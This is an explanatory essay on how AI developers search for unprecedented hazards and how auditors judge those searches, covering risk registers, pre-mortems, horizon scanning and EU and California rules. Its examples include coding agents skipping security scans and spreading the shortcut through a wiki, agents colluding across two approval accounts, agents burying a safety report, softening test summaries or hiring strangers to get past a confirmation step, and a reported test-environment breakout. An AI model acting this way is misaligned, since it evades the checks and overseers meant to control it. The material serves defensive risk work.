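# How to search for unprecedented AI hazards, and how auditors judge whether the search was real

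## What the register is for, and what an auditor has to establish

A risk register is the list an organisation keeps of what could go wrong. Each entry describes and assesses one risk, names an owner who is responsible for it, and sets out what the organisation plans to do about it. Managers use the register to decide where to spend money and staff time and, at a company that builds AI models, whether a model is ready for release. A risk missing from the register usually has nobody working on it.

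Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, have to think about harms that nobody has yet seen. Some deliberately search for such hazards, mostly with techniques from other fields. A hazard is a source of possible harm, stated together with the route by which it would cause that harm. "Misaligned AI" is not yet a hazard in this sense because it doesn't include a route. An unprecedented hazard has no past incident of its kind to learn from and is often missing from existing risk lists.

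Searching for unprecedented hazards is hard, but a company can easily imitate it by holding a workshop and keeping a record of it. This is ritual use, where people perform a technique so that they can show they performed it, with no effect on what the organisation believes or does. The paperwork can look much like that of a serious search.

### Why registers miss what has never happened

A register is usually built from incident data, but unprecedented hazards have none. Public collections of AI incidents exist, such as the AI Incident Database, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that many of them depend on voluntary reports. The reported events may be those that drew the most public attention, which are not necessarily the most likely or the most severe.

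Ownership is a second obstacle. Companies tend to assign each risk to whoever runs the product concerned, so nobody owns a hazard that arises between two products or between a developer and its customers. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same gap in supply chains, where blind spots form between systems because developers have no standard way to list their dependencies or to say who is responsible at each connection.

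Unprecedented hazards are also hard to measure. Frontier developers mostly decide whether a risk is acceptable by using capability thresholds, which are levels of model performance that trigger safeguards. Thresholds work for dangers that already have a test, but they work badly for harms that depend on how people deploy a model, and a hazard with no test produces no score to enter. Many safeguards are also so new that nobody can say how reliable they are. Without data, it is tempting to enter "low" under "likelihood" when all anyone knows is that the harm hasn't happened yet.

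An invented example shows what a register can still do under these conditions. Suppose a developer's coding agents (AI systems that program on their own) read and edit the same internal wiki. One agent finds that a security scan slows its work, skips the scan, and leaves a tip about the shortcut in the wiki. Other agents follow the tip. Retraining the first agent's model doesn't stop them, because the tip is still in the wiki. The developer knows of no earlier incident like this.

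| Field | Weak entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Emergent misbehaviour in multi-agent systems | Coding agents leave tips in shared files that lead later agents to skip security scans, and unscanned code reaches customers |
| Scope and assumptions | Blank | Internal coding agents only; assumes they can edit the wiki without human review |
| Origin | Safety team | Pre-mortem of 14 May, candidate 9, with a link to the notes |
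| Evidence | None to date | No known incident; a search of the wiki found three agent-written tips on avoiding slow checks, none about security |
| Assessment | Likelihood low, impact high | Severity high; six engineers put the likelihood over twelve months at between 2% and 30%, reasons on file |
| Owner | AI safety | Head of developer tools, by name |
| Action | Continue to monitor | Block agent edits to build instructions by 30 June; count skipped scans weekly |
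| Next review | Annual | On any skipped scan that follows a tip, or when agents gain access to another shared store |
| Changes | Blank | Version 3, 2 June: security team raised severity from medium |

No event could show the weak entry to be wrong, and "continue to monitor" doesn't specify what anyone should look at. The good entry is no more certain about the future, and its estimates span a fifteenfold range. But a colleague could check it next month, and could close it if agents lost permission to edit the wiki.

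Several of the register's fields follow a recommendation by Ziosi and colleagues that a register should document the scope and assumptions behind each round of identification, the methods used, and the changes between versions. Auditors need these fields most. Without the origin field, nobody can tell whether an entry came from a search or a template.

A fair objection to writing entries at this length is that speculative hazards are easy to invent, and a register with four hundred of them would make the twenty that matter hard to find. Candidate hazards are those that somebody has raised in a session but nobody has yet accepted or rejected. The answer is probably to be strict about which of them to accept, and to keep a rejection log that lists each one rejected, with the reasons, the date and who decided.

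### Five techniques and where they come from

Most methods for finding unprecedented AI hazards are older than frontier AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) draws on IEC 31010, a leading international standard on risk assessment techniques, and on methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. It selects ten techniques that an AI developer could use to assess catastrophic risks, favouring those that cope with rare, severe events and combine the views of different people. The ten include scenario analysis, which is used to identify risks, and the Delphi technique, which collects and collates expert judgements to analyse risks already identified. They do not include pre-mortems or horizon scanning, and the paper excludes red teaming as a method from information security. It also warns that the ten would not be enough for catastrophic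 AI risk.

The five techniques that matter for unprecedented hazards overlap only partly with that selection.

| Technique | What goes in | What it can find | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem: people assume a plan has already failed and write down why | A specific plan and people who know it well | Failures that insiders half suspect and have not raised | Anything beyond the knowledge of the people present |
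| Horizon scanning: a systematic search for early signs of developments not yet widely recognised | Papers, forums, incident reports and other outside signals | Hazards that start with a change elsewhere, such as a new tool or a new kind of attacker | Hazards with no outside trace, such as those of an unreleased model |
| Scenario workshop: a group builds or plays through detailed accounts of how harm could unfold | A starting situation and a mixed group | Harm that takes several steps, or several parties reacting to one another | Routes whose first step nobody thinks to include |
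| Structured expert elicitation: experts give judgements by a fixed procedure that limits bias and group pressure | Precise questions and a panel | How likely or severe a candidate hazard is, and where experts disagree | Whatever the questions leave out |
| Open-ended red teaming: adversarial testing without a fixed list of harms | A working model, access to it and time | Surprising behaviour that the model already shows | Harm that appears only at scale, in other settings or in later models |

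The right-hand column shows why to use more than one method. Pre-mortems and red teams miss different hazards, and a developer that relies on red teaming alone will learn a good deal about its current model but little about what happens when a million people build on it. Unlike the other methods, structured elicitation is much better at weighing hazards than at finding them.

Three years after Koessler and Schuett's review, the field still has no agreed method for this job. The classical techniques assume a system with boundaries. In a hazard and operability study, for instance, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to a system's parameters and asks what each deviation from the design intent would cause. Every pipe in a chemical plant has a design intent, but a general-purpose model has nothing so definite because its users decide what it is for.

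Ziosi and colleagues list the systematic identification of events with no historical precedent as an open problem. They class it as a misfit with traditional risk management, separate from problems where everyone agrees what to do but companies fail to do it. If they are right, an auditor cannot judge a company's search by checking it against an accepted procedure, because none exists.

### The auditor's three questions

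What the auditor can do is take each technique that a company says it used and ask:

1. Did people carry it out?
2. Did they carry it out in a way that could have found something new?
3. Did it change the register or a decision?

Attendance lists, dated notes and participants' recollections will normally show that a session took place. This evidence is the easiest to collect and to fake, and an audit that checks nothing else will pass almost any session held only for show.

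Whether the session could have found anything new depends on its design. If a launch team holds a pre-mortem by itself, two days after executives approved the launch, with last year's register on the screen as a prompt, the notes will show that the session happened. But it had almost no chance of finding an unfamiliar hazard, or of making a difference if it found one. So the auditor checks who came, what they had in front of them, how much time remained before the decision, and whether a junior person could say something unwelcome.

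Change in the register is the best evidence of the three and also the easiest to misread. Ritual use leaves the register unchanged, but so does an honest search that finds nothing. The rejection log helps an auditor distinguish them, because a serious session nearly always produces candidates that someone has to reject for a reason. A changed register doesn't prove much by itself either, since a manager may have chosen the new entries beforehand and used the workshop to make them look like its findings. Koessler and Schuett recognized the underlying problem in 2023, when they told companies to set up structures and processes so that the results of risk assessments affect decisions.

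None of the three questions covers whether the register is complete, because no auditor can list the hazards that everyone has missed. An audit can offer at most reasonable assurance (a high but not absolute level of confidence) about the search, but not about the future.

### Who the auditors are

Four kinds of people do this work, and their access differs. Internal auditors are employees who report to the board or a board committee and don't belong to the teams they examine. They can usually read raw session notes and talk to anyone. A contracted external auditor sees whatever the contract allows. A regulator can demand documents by law, but has many companies to watch. Outside evaluators test the model itself and may never see the register, but their findings are a useful check on it. If an evaluator finds within a week a behaviour that the company's own search missed, the auditor has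 reason to ask why.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models in the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, divides responsibility for risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance means telling the board, or a similar independent body, whether the company's risk processes are adequate. The Chapter suggests that a chief audit executive, for example, could do this, supported by an internal audit function and by external assurance "as appropriate", which leaves a company considerable room to do without an outside auditor. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis, concentrates on the division of responsibilities because that is what most needs clarifying, and supplies a detailed checklist.

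The Chapter is firmer on outside evaluators. Companies must have adequately qualified, independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. One applies when the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. The other applies when the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. To qualify, the company must, among other things, have identified the model's risks and foresee no scenario materially different from those of the older model. A company whose search finds nothing new can therefore skip the outside evaluation, if benchmark scores and known differences between the models also permit it. This gives companies an incentive to find nothing, which auditors should keep in mind when a search reports no new hazards.

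### What the EU Code requires of the search

The Code is one voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and companies that do not sign it must meet those duties by other means. The Safety and Security Chapter covers models "with systemic risk", a status that the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The chapter's drafters had 5 to 15 companies in mind.

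Measure 2.1 covers how signatories identify risks. They must always treat four specified risks as present: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also compile a wider list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing partly on incidents and near misses. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which are systemic.

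An unprecedented hazard could enter at this second part, or drop out unnoticed. The Chapter never uses the term "risk register" and does not expressly require a company to list the risks it considered and discarded.

Under Measure 2.2, signatories develop scenarios for each risk they have already identified, so a company can satisfy the measure by writing scenarios for the four specified risks and any others it has listed. A scenario workshop like those in the table above, by contrast, looks for hazards nobody has listed.

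Measure 3.1 is about gathering information that does not depend on a particular model. It lists eight methods, including literature reviews, forecasting of general trends, and expert interviews or panels. The list is worded with "such as" and "and/or", so the methods are examples and no single one is compulsory. It does not name pre-mortems or horizon scanning, although web searches, literature reviews and forecasting together would cover much of what a horizon scan does.

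Under Measure 3.2, by contrast, model evaluations must include open-ended testing, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Open-ended red teaming is therefore the only one of the five techniques with a close counterpart that signatories must carry out. However, Measures 3.1 and 3.2 are both part of the analysis of risks that the company has already identified. Information gathered under Measure 3.1 feeds back into the list in Measure 2.1. There is no equally explicit provision for adding unexpected test results to that list, only a general instruction to take relevant information about the model into account.

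Signatories must also describe the identification process in their report on each model (Measure 7.3) and keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the EU's AI Office on request (Measure 10.1). An auditor could reasonably argue that rejecting a serious candidate hazard is a key decision. However, the ten-year retention rule comes directly after a list of technical documents, and it is unclear whether it also applies to these process records. A separate measure on risk culture deals with whether staff can challenge decisions.

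### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. It can now demand documents (Article 91 of the Act), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

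The Office has started to use these powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2 December) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Document requests suit the first of the auditor's questions well. The other two need people who can read session notes with some scepticism, and the Office has few of them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Chapter had asked for a safety unit of 100. They had also asked for a foresight team inside the Office, arguing that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier".

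### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *California SB 53* (2025), has nothing comparable to Measure 2.1. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Any other kind of hazard falls outside the definition, however severe. From 2027 a state department will recommend annual updates to the definitions of who and what the law covers, but it does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

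In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. The law did not cover the episode (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called that a mistake. A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars falls below the law's catastrophic threshold, even if it is the first of its kind.

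California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach ten matters, including capability thresholds, the use of third parties, and risks from the company's internal use of its own models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use. The section doesn't include any technique for finding hazards. This fits the law's design, which GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes as trusting companies to devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on similar themes, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

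SB 53 can still indirectly require a developer to search for unprecedented hazards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that the commitments in a developer's framework are legally binding. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer complies with them. A developer whose framework promises a pre-mortem before every major release therefore has to hold one each time. Because a developer that makes no such promise has no such duty, cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

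## Running a pre-mortem

The psychologist Gary Klein invented the pre-mortem, in which participants assume the plan has already failed, to get people to voice their doubts. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) attributes part of the high failure rate of projects to people keeping their doubts to themselves during planning.

McDermott (2023), of the US research organisation MITRE, saw Klein demonstrate the problem in a class. Klein gave the audience time to study the agenda, asked for comments and got none. Then he asked who had silently questioned it, and many people raised their hands. McDermott had noticed oddities too, but had assumed Klein had a reason for them. Employees who read a launch plan by their company's chief scientist probably make the same assumption.

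### The procedure

Published versions differ in wording and length but follow much the same order.

1. **State the plan.** Somebody who knows the plan well explains it to the group. The Savannah River nuclear site in the United States has run pre-mortems for years, and its briefings cover the first period of operation as well as construction, so that people also think about failures in use. The details come from EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 review by an association of US Department of Energy contractors.
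2. **Declare that it has failed.** The facilitator announces the failure as a fact and gives no cause. In the US National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, which adapts Klein's instructions, the facilitator looks into a crystal ball that is too cheap to show the reason.
3. **Write alone.** Nobody talks. The Weather Service allows three minutes. Savannah River allows up to twenty, and the facilitator moves on when fewer than a fifth of the people are writing at the same time.
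4. **Collect the reasons one at a time.** Each person reads out one reason, and the group keeps going round until every list is empty. The facilitator writes each reason where everyone can see it. Klein has the project manager go first, which may make it easier for others to admit weaknesses.
5. **Group them.** The team sorts the reasons by the part of the plan they concern and merges duplicates.
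6. **Assign follow-up.** The Weather Service's teams deal with the two or three most worrying items straight away, book another meeting for the rest, and reread the whole list every three to four months.

Klein's method is a way to improve a plan that will go ahead anyway. Koller and Lovallo place the exercise after the decision to proceed and say that it isn't meant to change that decision. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), guessed that a pre-mortem would usually lead people to adjust a plan and seldom to abandon it. A developer looking for severe hazards should hold the exercise before deciding to launch, because some of those hazards ought to stop the launch. EFCOG recommends an early session, before the team has committed to steps it can't reverse, and adds that people feel less guilty about criticising a plan at that stage.

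Koller and Lovallo also advise that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session.

### A worked example

The register entry about agents that skip security scans gave its origin as a pre-mortem of 14 May. Suppose that the developer held it because of a new plan. Its coding agents can already edit the company wiki. From 1 July they are to have standing access to the ticket system, staff chat, the cloud accounts and the store of test results, with no human approving each use. Eight people attend, and a facilitator from another department reads this aloud:

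> It is 14 May next year. Since July our agents have had standing access to tickets, staff chat, the cloud accounts and our test results. People outside this company have been seriously harmed, and we have switched the agents off. Nothing in our risk register explains what happened. Work alone in silence for ten minutes and write down every cause you can think of. For each one, say which agent or person did what, which access made it possible, what happened next and who got hurt. At least one cause must start with a decision that someone in this room made.

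The sentence about the risk register is meant to push people past the hazards the company already lists. Klein's instructions contain nothing like it, and none of the experiments described below tested it.

The notes people write in ten minutes are rough, so the facilitator has to ask how each one could lead to harm before it becomes a usable hazard statement.

| Line on the sheet | Hazard statement after questions | Sheets with the same idea |
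|---|---|---|
| "They teach each other bad habits" | Coding agents leave tips in shared files that lead later agents to skip security scans, and unscanned code reaches customers | 2 of 8 |
| "Two keys, one brain" | Copying a model's weights needs approval from two accounts; agents built on the same model come to run both, approve a request that a human would have questioned, and let an attacker take the weights | 1 of 8 |
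| "Nobody reads tickets any more" | An agent that tidies the ticket system merges an employee's report of dangerous model behaviour into a routine bug, and the company releases the model before the safety team sees the report | 3 of 8 |
| "Summaries got rosier" | Agents that summarise test results copy the style of summaries that the release committee accepted quickly, and a warning about a dangerous capability drops out | 1 of 8 |

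Someone will also write that an outsider plants instructions in a support ticket. The register probably already lists this hazard, so the facilitator marks it as known and moves on.

The right-hand column comes from a good practice that Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*. Each time someone in their session read out a failure, the others raised their hands if they had written it too. McDermott's advice to accept only new answers keeps the round moving, but without a show of hands it hides how many people wrote the same failure.

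At Savannah River, participants can quickly rank the results by each placing about three sticky notes on the risks that worry them most. This works for construction projects, but an unprecedented hazard will often occur to only one person in the room, and "Two keys, one brain" could easily get a single vote. All four statements should go forward as candidate hazards, regardless of their vote counts, to whoever decides what enters the register.

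### Where the 30% figure comes from

Pre-mortems rely on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened and explaining it. Klein wrote that a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that it increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The figure is widely repeated, for example in EFCOG's review, which gives it as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

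As Collins points out in *The premortem*, the experiment showed only that people who imagined an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so somebody who listed thirteen reasons instead of ten would have improved by 30% even if the extra three were nonsense.

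### What the later experiments measured

Most later experiments measured how confident people felt. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu pandemic under five conditions. According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

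The rebound should bother anyone who uses the method for safety. The students felt better about a plan because of untested fixes they had just thought of, and a launch team could do the same.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop in confidence. They gave 53 students a plan in which a university tells its members to change their email passwords after a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. But lower confidence is only an improvement if people were too confident to begin with, and the experiment could not show whether they were.

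The best evidence that a pre-mortem changes what people do comes from army cadets at Michigan Technological University. Small teams attempted six field challenges, planning half with a short pre-mortem and half with their usual method. With the pre-mortem, they made fewer errors and fixated less while solving problems, and they took no longer overall. *Premortem light* (2016) gives the number of cadets as 48, but the final count was 52. The result is encouraging, although teams in a field challenge discover their mistakes within minutes, and a team that designs a permission system badly may not discover its mistakes for a year.

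Two further experiments at the same university compared the pre-mortem with asking people for the worst case. In the first, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. In the second, 82 people worked on a complex plan that was unfamiliar to them, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons. Someone with time could therefore use both, but the results don't show which kinds of reasons were more accurate.

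A set of larger studies is less favourable. *Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball results (937 people), predicted fantasy football results (708), set themselves health goals (615) or solved anagrams (85). Some imagined they had done badly and explained why. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise.

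The pre-mortem again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. It didn't affect whether they then did anything to improve their results.

These people were working alone on their own predictions, so the finding may not fully apply to a team with a shared plan. It could still apply, because staff who imagine a disaster involving their own agents can blame a hostile state, a careless customer or a clumsy regulator. Some of those causes will be real hazards, but a sheet that lists nothing else leaves out every decision the company could change. The prompt in the worked example therefore requires at least one cause that began with someone in the room. Whether this requirement corrects the bias is unknown.

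### Whether the reasons are new or right

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared the pre-mortem with ordinary brainstorming to test whether it finds hazards that people would otherwise miss. As Collins describes the design, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only had a contact fuse, and to recommend changes. The scenario came from a real case in which the people responsible had missed serious risks.

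A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they more often found the risks that people had missed in the real case.

This is the most relevant result in the literature, but it rests on one scenario and roughly twenty teams. The panel could also reward a team for rediscovering a hazard that history had already revealed, which nobody can do for a hazard that hasn't happened yet. And a developer's staff know much less about how thousands of agents will behave once they share a company's systems than torpedo engineers know about fuses.

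EFCOG's review covers 39 pre-mortems held at Savannah River over almost eight years. They produced 1,232 risks, with between 11 and 60 per session, and an average session took about three hours. Of 425 risks that reached project registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems, and the other 112 came from later reviews that went through each project activity by activity.

The pre-mortem came before the reviews, so it could find the obvious risks first, and the figures don't show that it is three times as good. The two methods also found similar proportions of major, moderate and low risks. The figures show where register entries came from, but not how many of the risks were new to the organisation or later materialised.

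Bettin and colleagues ran two pre-mortems on a system they were designing to lend tablets through rural libraries, so that people with little computer experience can get help from a human tutor by video. In a total of an hour and a half, the team of six listed 30 failures and 33 possible solutions. At the end they marked the ideas that no member had considered before, which included 15 of the solutions.

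One imagined failure was that a librarian might make the device sound difficult to use, which led the team to notice that every librarian they had worked with was already an enthusiast. An AI developer would hope for this sort of discovery, since its own staff are unusually skilled and motivated users of its agents. Bettin and colleagues still warn that the method cannot guarantee completeness, and that in high-hazard fields it should only complement more deliberate methods.

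*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (October 2026) gives language models a pre-mortem prompt for forecasting questions. The answers to those questions eventually become known, whereas a search for unprecedented hazards has no such answers to check against.

### Why people should write before they talk

EFCOG argues for silence because the most vocal people dominate ordinary brainstorming. Others follow their line of thought, go off on a tangent or start solving the first problem someone mentions. Keysor and colleagues cite a 1991 meta-analysis which found that people who brainstorm together produce fewer unique ideas than similar people working alone.

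Klein gives an example from a military software project. One team member, who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the pre-mortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers had already built a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The project needed both pieces of information, and an open discussion had brought out neither.

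There is less experimental support than the anecdotes suggest. In a second experiment, Keysor and colleagues had 43 students do a pre-mortem either alone or with a group stage. They found no significant difference in the students' confidence or in how well the students thought they understood the plan, and they did not report the number or quality of ideas. In the 82-person experiment, groups produced more solutions than individuals.

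Savannah River has people write down failures alone and then work out responses together, which is probably the sensible arrangement. The ten minutes of silent writing would be worthwhile even if they added no ideas, because they produce a record of what each person thought before hearing the boss. Devil's advocacy, where one person is appointed to argue against the plan, doesn't record what the rest of the group thought.

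### How bad a failure, and how many

In Klein's version, the leader says that the project has failed spectacularly. The Weather Service describes a disaster so embarrassing that the team members no longer speak to one another. Savannah River's facilitator describes a project that is far over budget and long overdue, with lawsuits and dismissals to follow.

Each of these is severe for the organisation. A team that hears about budgets and embarrassment will fill its sheets with late deliveries and bad press. For a search of this kind, the prompt has to state that people were harmed but leave open what sort of harm it was. Specifying human extinction would probably backfire, since people could write "the AI took over" and feel that they had finished.

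MITRE has a variant that may help. Participants describe the failure and its outcomes in vivid detail before explaining what caused it. This lets each person choose a different disaster, but it takes longer and makes the sheets harder to compare.

Assuming a single failure is simplest, but a broad plan may need several. Bettin and colleagues held one pre-mortem on the tutoring session and another on borrowing and returning the device, because they wanted failures from every stage of use. The developer in the example could hold one for the cloud accounts and another for the test results. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* asks for two opposite failures, one where the consensus forecast was far too high and one where it was far too low. A pre-mortem on agents could likewise assume first that the safeguards were too weak, and then that they caused the damage, for instance by shutting down every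 agent during an emergency that only the agents could handle.

### The records a pre-mortem leaves

Some people who believe in pre-mortems deliberately leave no records. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) describes using the technique on US defence strategies and plans. Miller and Rosenblum report that it always taught them something new across a couple of dozen concept reviews. They worked quietly in a trusted group and wrote nothing down because they feared that internal opponents would use the list of problems to attack a plan, that the press or Congress would get hold of the list, and that participants would water the plan down in a futile attempt to remove all risk.

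An AI developer has similar worries, and its lawyers will raise others. But if it keeps no notes, an auditor has to rely on people's memories and can't tell a candid session from one that never took place. Restricting who may read the notes deals with most of the fear of leaks and does much less harm to the audit.

The file for the 14 May session should contain the version of the plan that people read, the exact prompt the facilitator read out, and the names and roles of those present. It should also include a photograph of the board, the hazard statements with their show-of-hands counts, and a named person and date for each follow-up. Later entries should show that somebody reread the list. These records are useful, but one person could fabricate all of them in an afternoon without holding a session.

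The individual sheets are much harder to fake. Eight people writing separately use different words, leave sentences unfinished, repeat one another by accident and include some bad ideas. If all eight sheets use the register's phrases, or list the same five hazards in the same order, the participants probably copied. An auditor should also be suspicious if every sheet is about delay and publicity, though the prompt is then a more likely cause than copying.

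The facilitator should collect or photograph the sheets before anyone reads aloud, because people edit their lists once they hear what others think. The sheets can have numbers instead of names, as long as the facilitator keeps a list of who wrote which sheet. Suppose the auditor finds "Two keys, one brain" on sheet 6 and nothing like it on the board. The facilitator may have dropped it, or its writer may have decided not to read it out after the head of infrastructure praised the approval system. The auditor can use the facilitator's list to find the writer and ask.

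## Running a horizon scan

A horizon scan, unlike a pre-mortem, draws on signs from outside the organisation. A group then decides which signs deserve attention. Conservation scientists have scanned for new threats and opportunities for wildlife every year since 2009. Researchers who study biological risks have adapted their method, and much of the evidence about scanning comes from these two fields.

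### Exploratory and issue-centred scanning

Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish exploratory scanning from issue-centred scanning. Exploratory scanning looks for the first signals of issues that nobody has listed. Issue-centred scanning starts with a listed issue and looks for further signals that it is or isn't emerging.

If a developer's register has an entry about coding agents that leave each other tips on skipping security scans, an analyst who searches every month for similar behaviour at other companies is doing issue-centred scanning. The results may change the existing entry's likelihood or justify closing it. A colleague who reads widely might come across a small website where AI agents pay strangers to do odd jobs, and notice that one of the jobs is clicking "confirm". This suggests a hazard that the register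 lacks: an agent that needs a human to confirm a payment could hire a stranger to do it, and a customer could lose the money to fraud. A search built around existing entries would find this hazard only by accident, so adding unprecedented hazards to the register requires exploratory scanning.

Companies can easily end up doing issue-centred scanning because it is simpler to automate. Most tools that collect online material need keywords, and as Wintle and colleagues point out, choosing keywords requires some idea of what you are looking for. A dashboard of alerts for "bioweapon" and "deepfake" is issue-centred however many articles it gathers. An auditor has to ask which kind of scanning a company does, because a policy that promises "horizon scanning" could mean either.

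### From seventy issues to twenty

*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) shows the usual procedure in detail. The scan's 27 participants came from universities, industry, policy and security. Each consulted colleagues and submitted short summaries of two to five issues.

The organisers first had to decide how broad an issue should be. Very broad issues, such as "regulation of bioengineering", tend to score well because they contain many smaller ones, but they are usually already familiar and too vague to guide a decision. So the organisers circulated one example written at five levels of detail and asked for issues near the middle. In the AI example, "misuse of agents" would be too broad, a single advert on the odd-jobs website would be too narrow, and "agents hire strangers to get past confirmation steps" would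 be about right.

After merging duplicates, the organisers had 70 issues. They removed the submitters' names and sent the list to everyone. Each participant privately gave every issue a score from 1 to 1,000 for suitability, a mixture of plausibility, novelty and potential impact, and noted whether they had heard of it before. Some people give everything between 400 and 600 while others use the whole scale, so the organisers converted each score into a Z score:

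*z* = (score − that person's average score) ÷ that person's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a person's scores spread. For someone with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 50, a 600 becomes a standardized score of 2. For someone with the same average and a standard deviation of 250, a 750 becomes only 1, because high scores are less unusual for that person.

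The organisers ranked the issues by average Z score. Before dropping the low-scoring issues, they let participants save any they still wanted to discuss. Participants saved two, a third came in later, and 34 issues went forward. An AI developer should copy this step, since averaging can easily eliminate an idea that only one or two people understand.

Two or three people then gathered evidence on whether each remaining issue was plausible, new and important enough to keep. They had not submitted the issue and were generally not experts in it. The conservation scans also use non-experts, because they may have fewer preconceptions and the experts will contribute their knowledge anyway. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) calls people in this role "cynics". CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk,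 also suggests secretly asking a few participants to criticise whatever consensus forms.

At a workshop, the group discussed each issue, and the organisers told them what share of participants had already heard of it. Everyone then scored the issues again in private. Repeated anonymous scoring comes from the Delphi technique, which doesn't normally include open discussion. The 20 highest-scoring issues made the final list, after the group merged two of them and replaced "brain–machine interfaces", which it considered off-topic.

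### What became of the 2009 issues

*Ten Years On*, by Sutherland and colleagues, is the best review of how a past scan turned out. It revisits the 15 issues from the first conservation scan. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had gone on to have widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

To reach these verdicts, the reviewers wrote a short review of each topic, counted its mentions in scientific papers and news media before and after 2009, and held a Delphi-style scoring round on how much its importance had changed. In a separate survey, 12 conservation organisations reported in 2010, and again in 2018, whether they knew of the issues. In 2010, 77% had not heard of microplastics and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat, which is good evidence that the scan had found things its audience didn't know.

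It is hard to say how impressive it is that 11 of the 15 issues had at least moderate effects. The people who ran the scan were reviewing their own work. Article counts measure attention, which the scan itself may have increased. Nobody compared the list with 15 issues chosen by one well-read scientist, or with the issues that narrowly missed inclusion. Wintle and colleagues say that researchers still need to look at what the scans missed. Without that, a high hit rate could mean only that the group chose issues that were already likely to matter.

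Counting how many predictions came true also penalises warnings that helped prevent the harm. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) gives the example of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, a feared outcome that international agreements partly averted. A reviewer who looked only at outcomes could record this as a false alarm. A developer that wants to judge its scans later should therefore record what it did about each issue as well as what happened.

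### Scans of AI

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists horizon scanning among the techniques not yet widely used in AI risk assessment. Several scans on AI have appeared since then or shortly before, but the four described here cover its effects on particular fields, and none covers hazards in a developer's own models.

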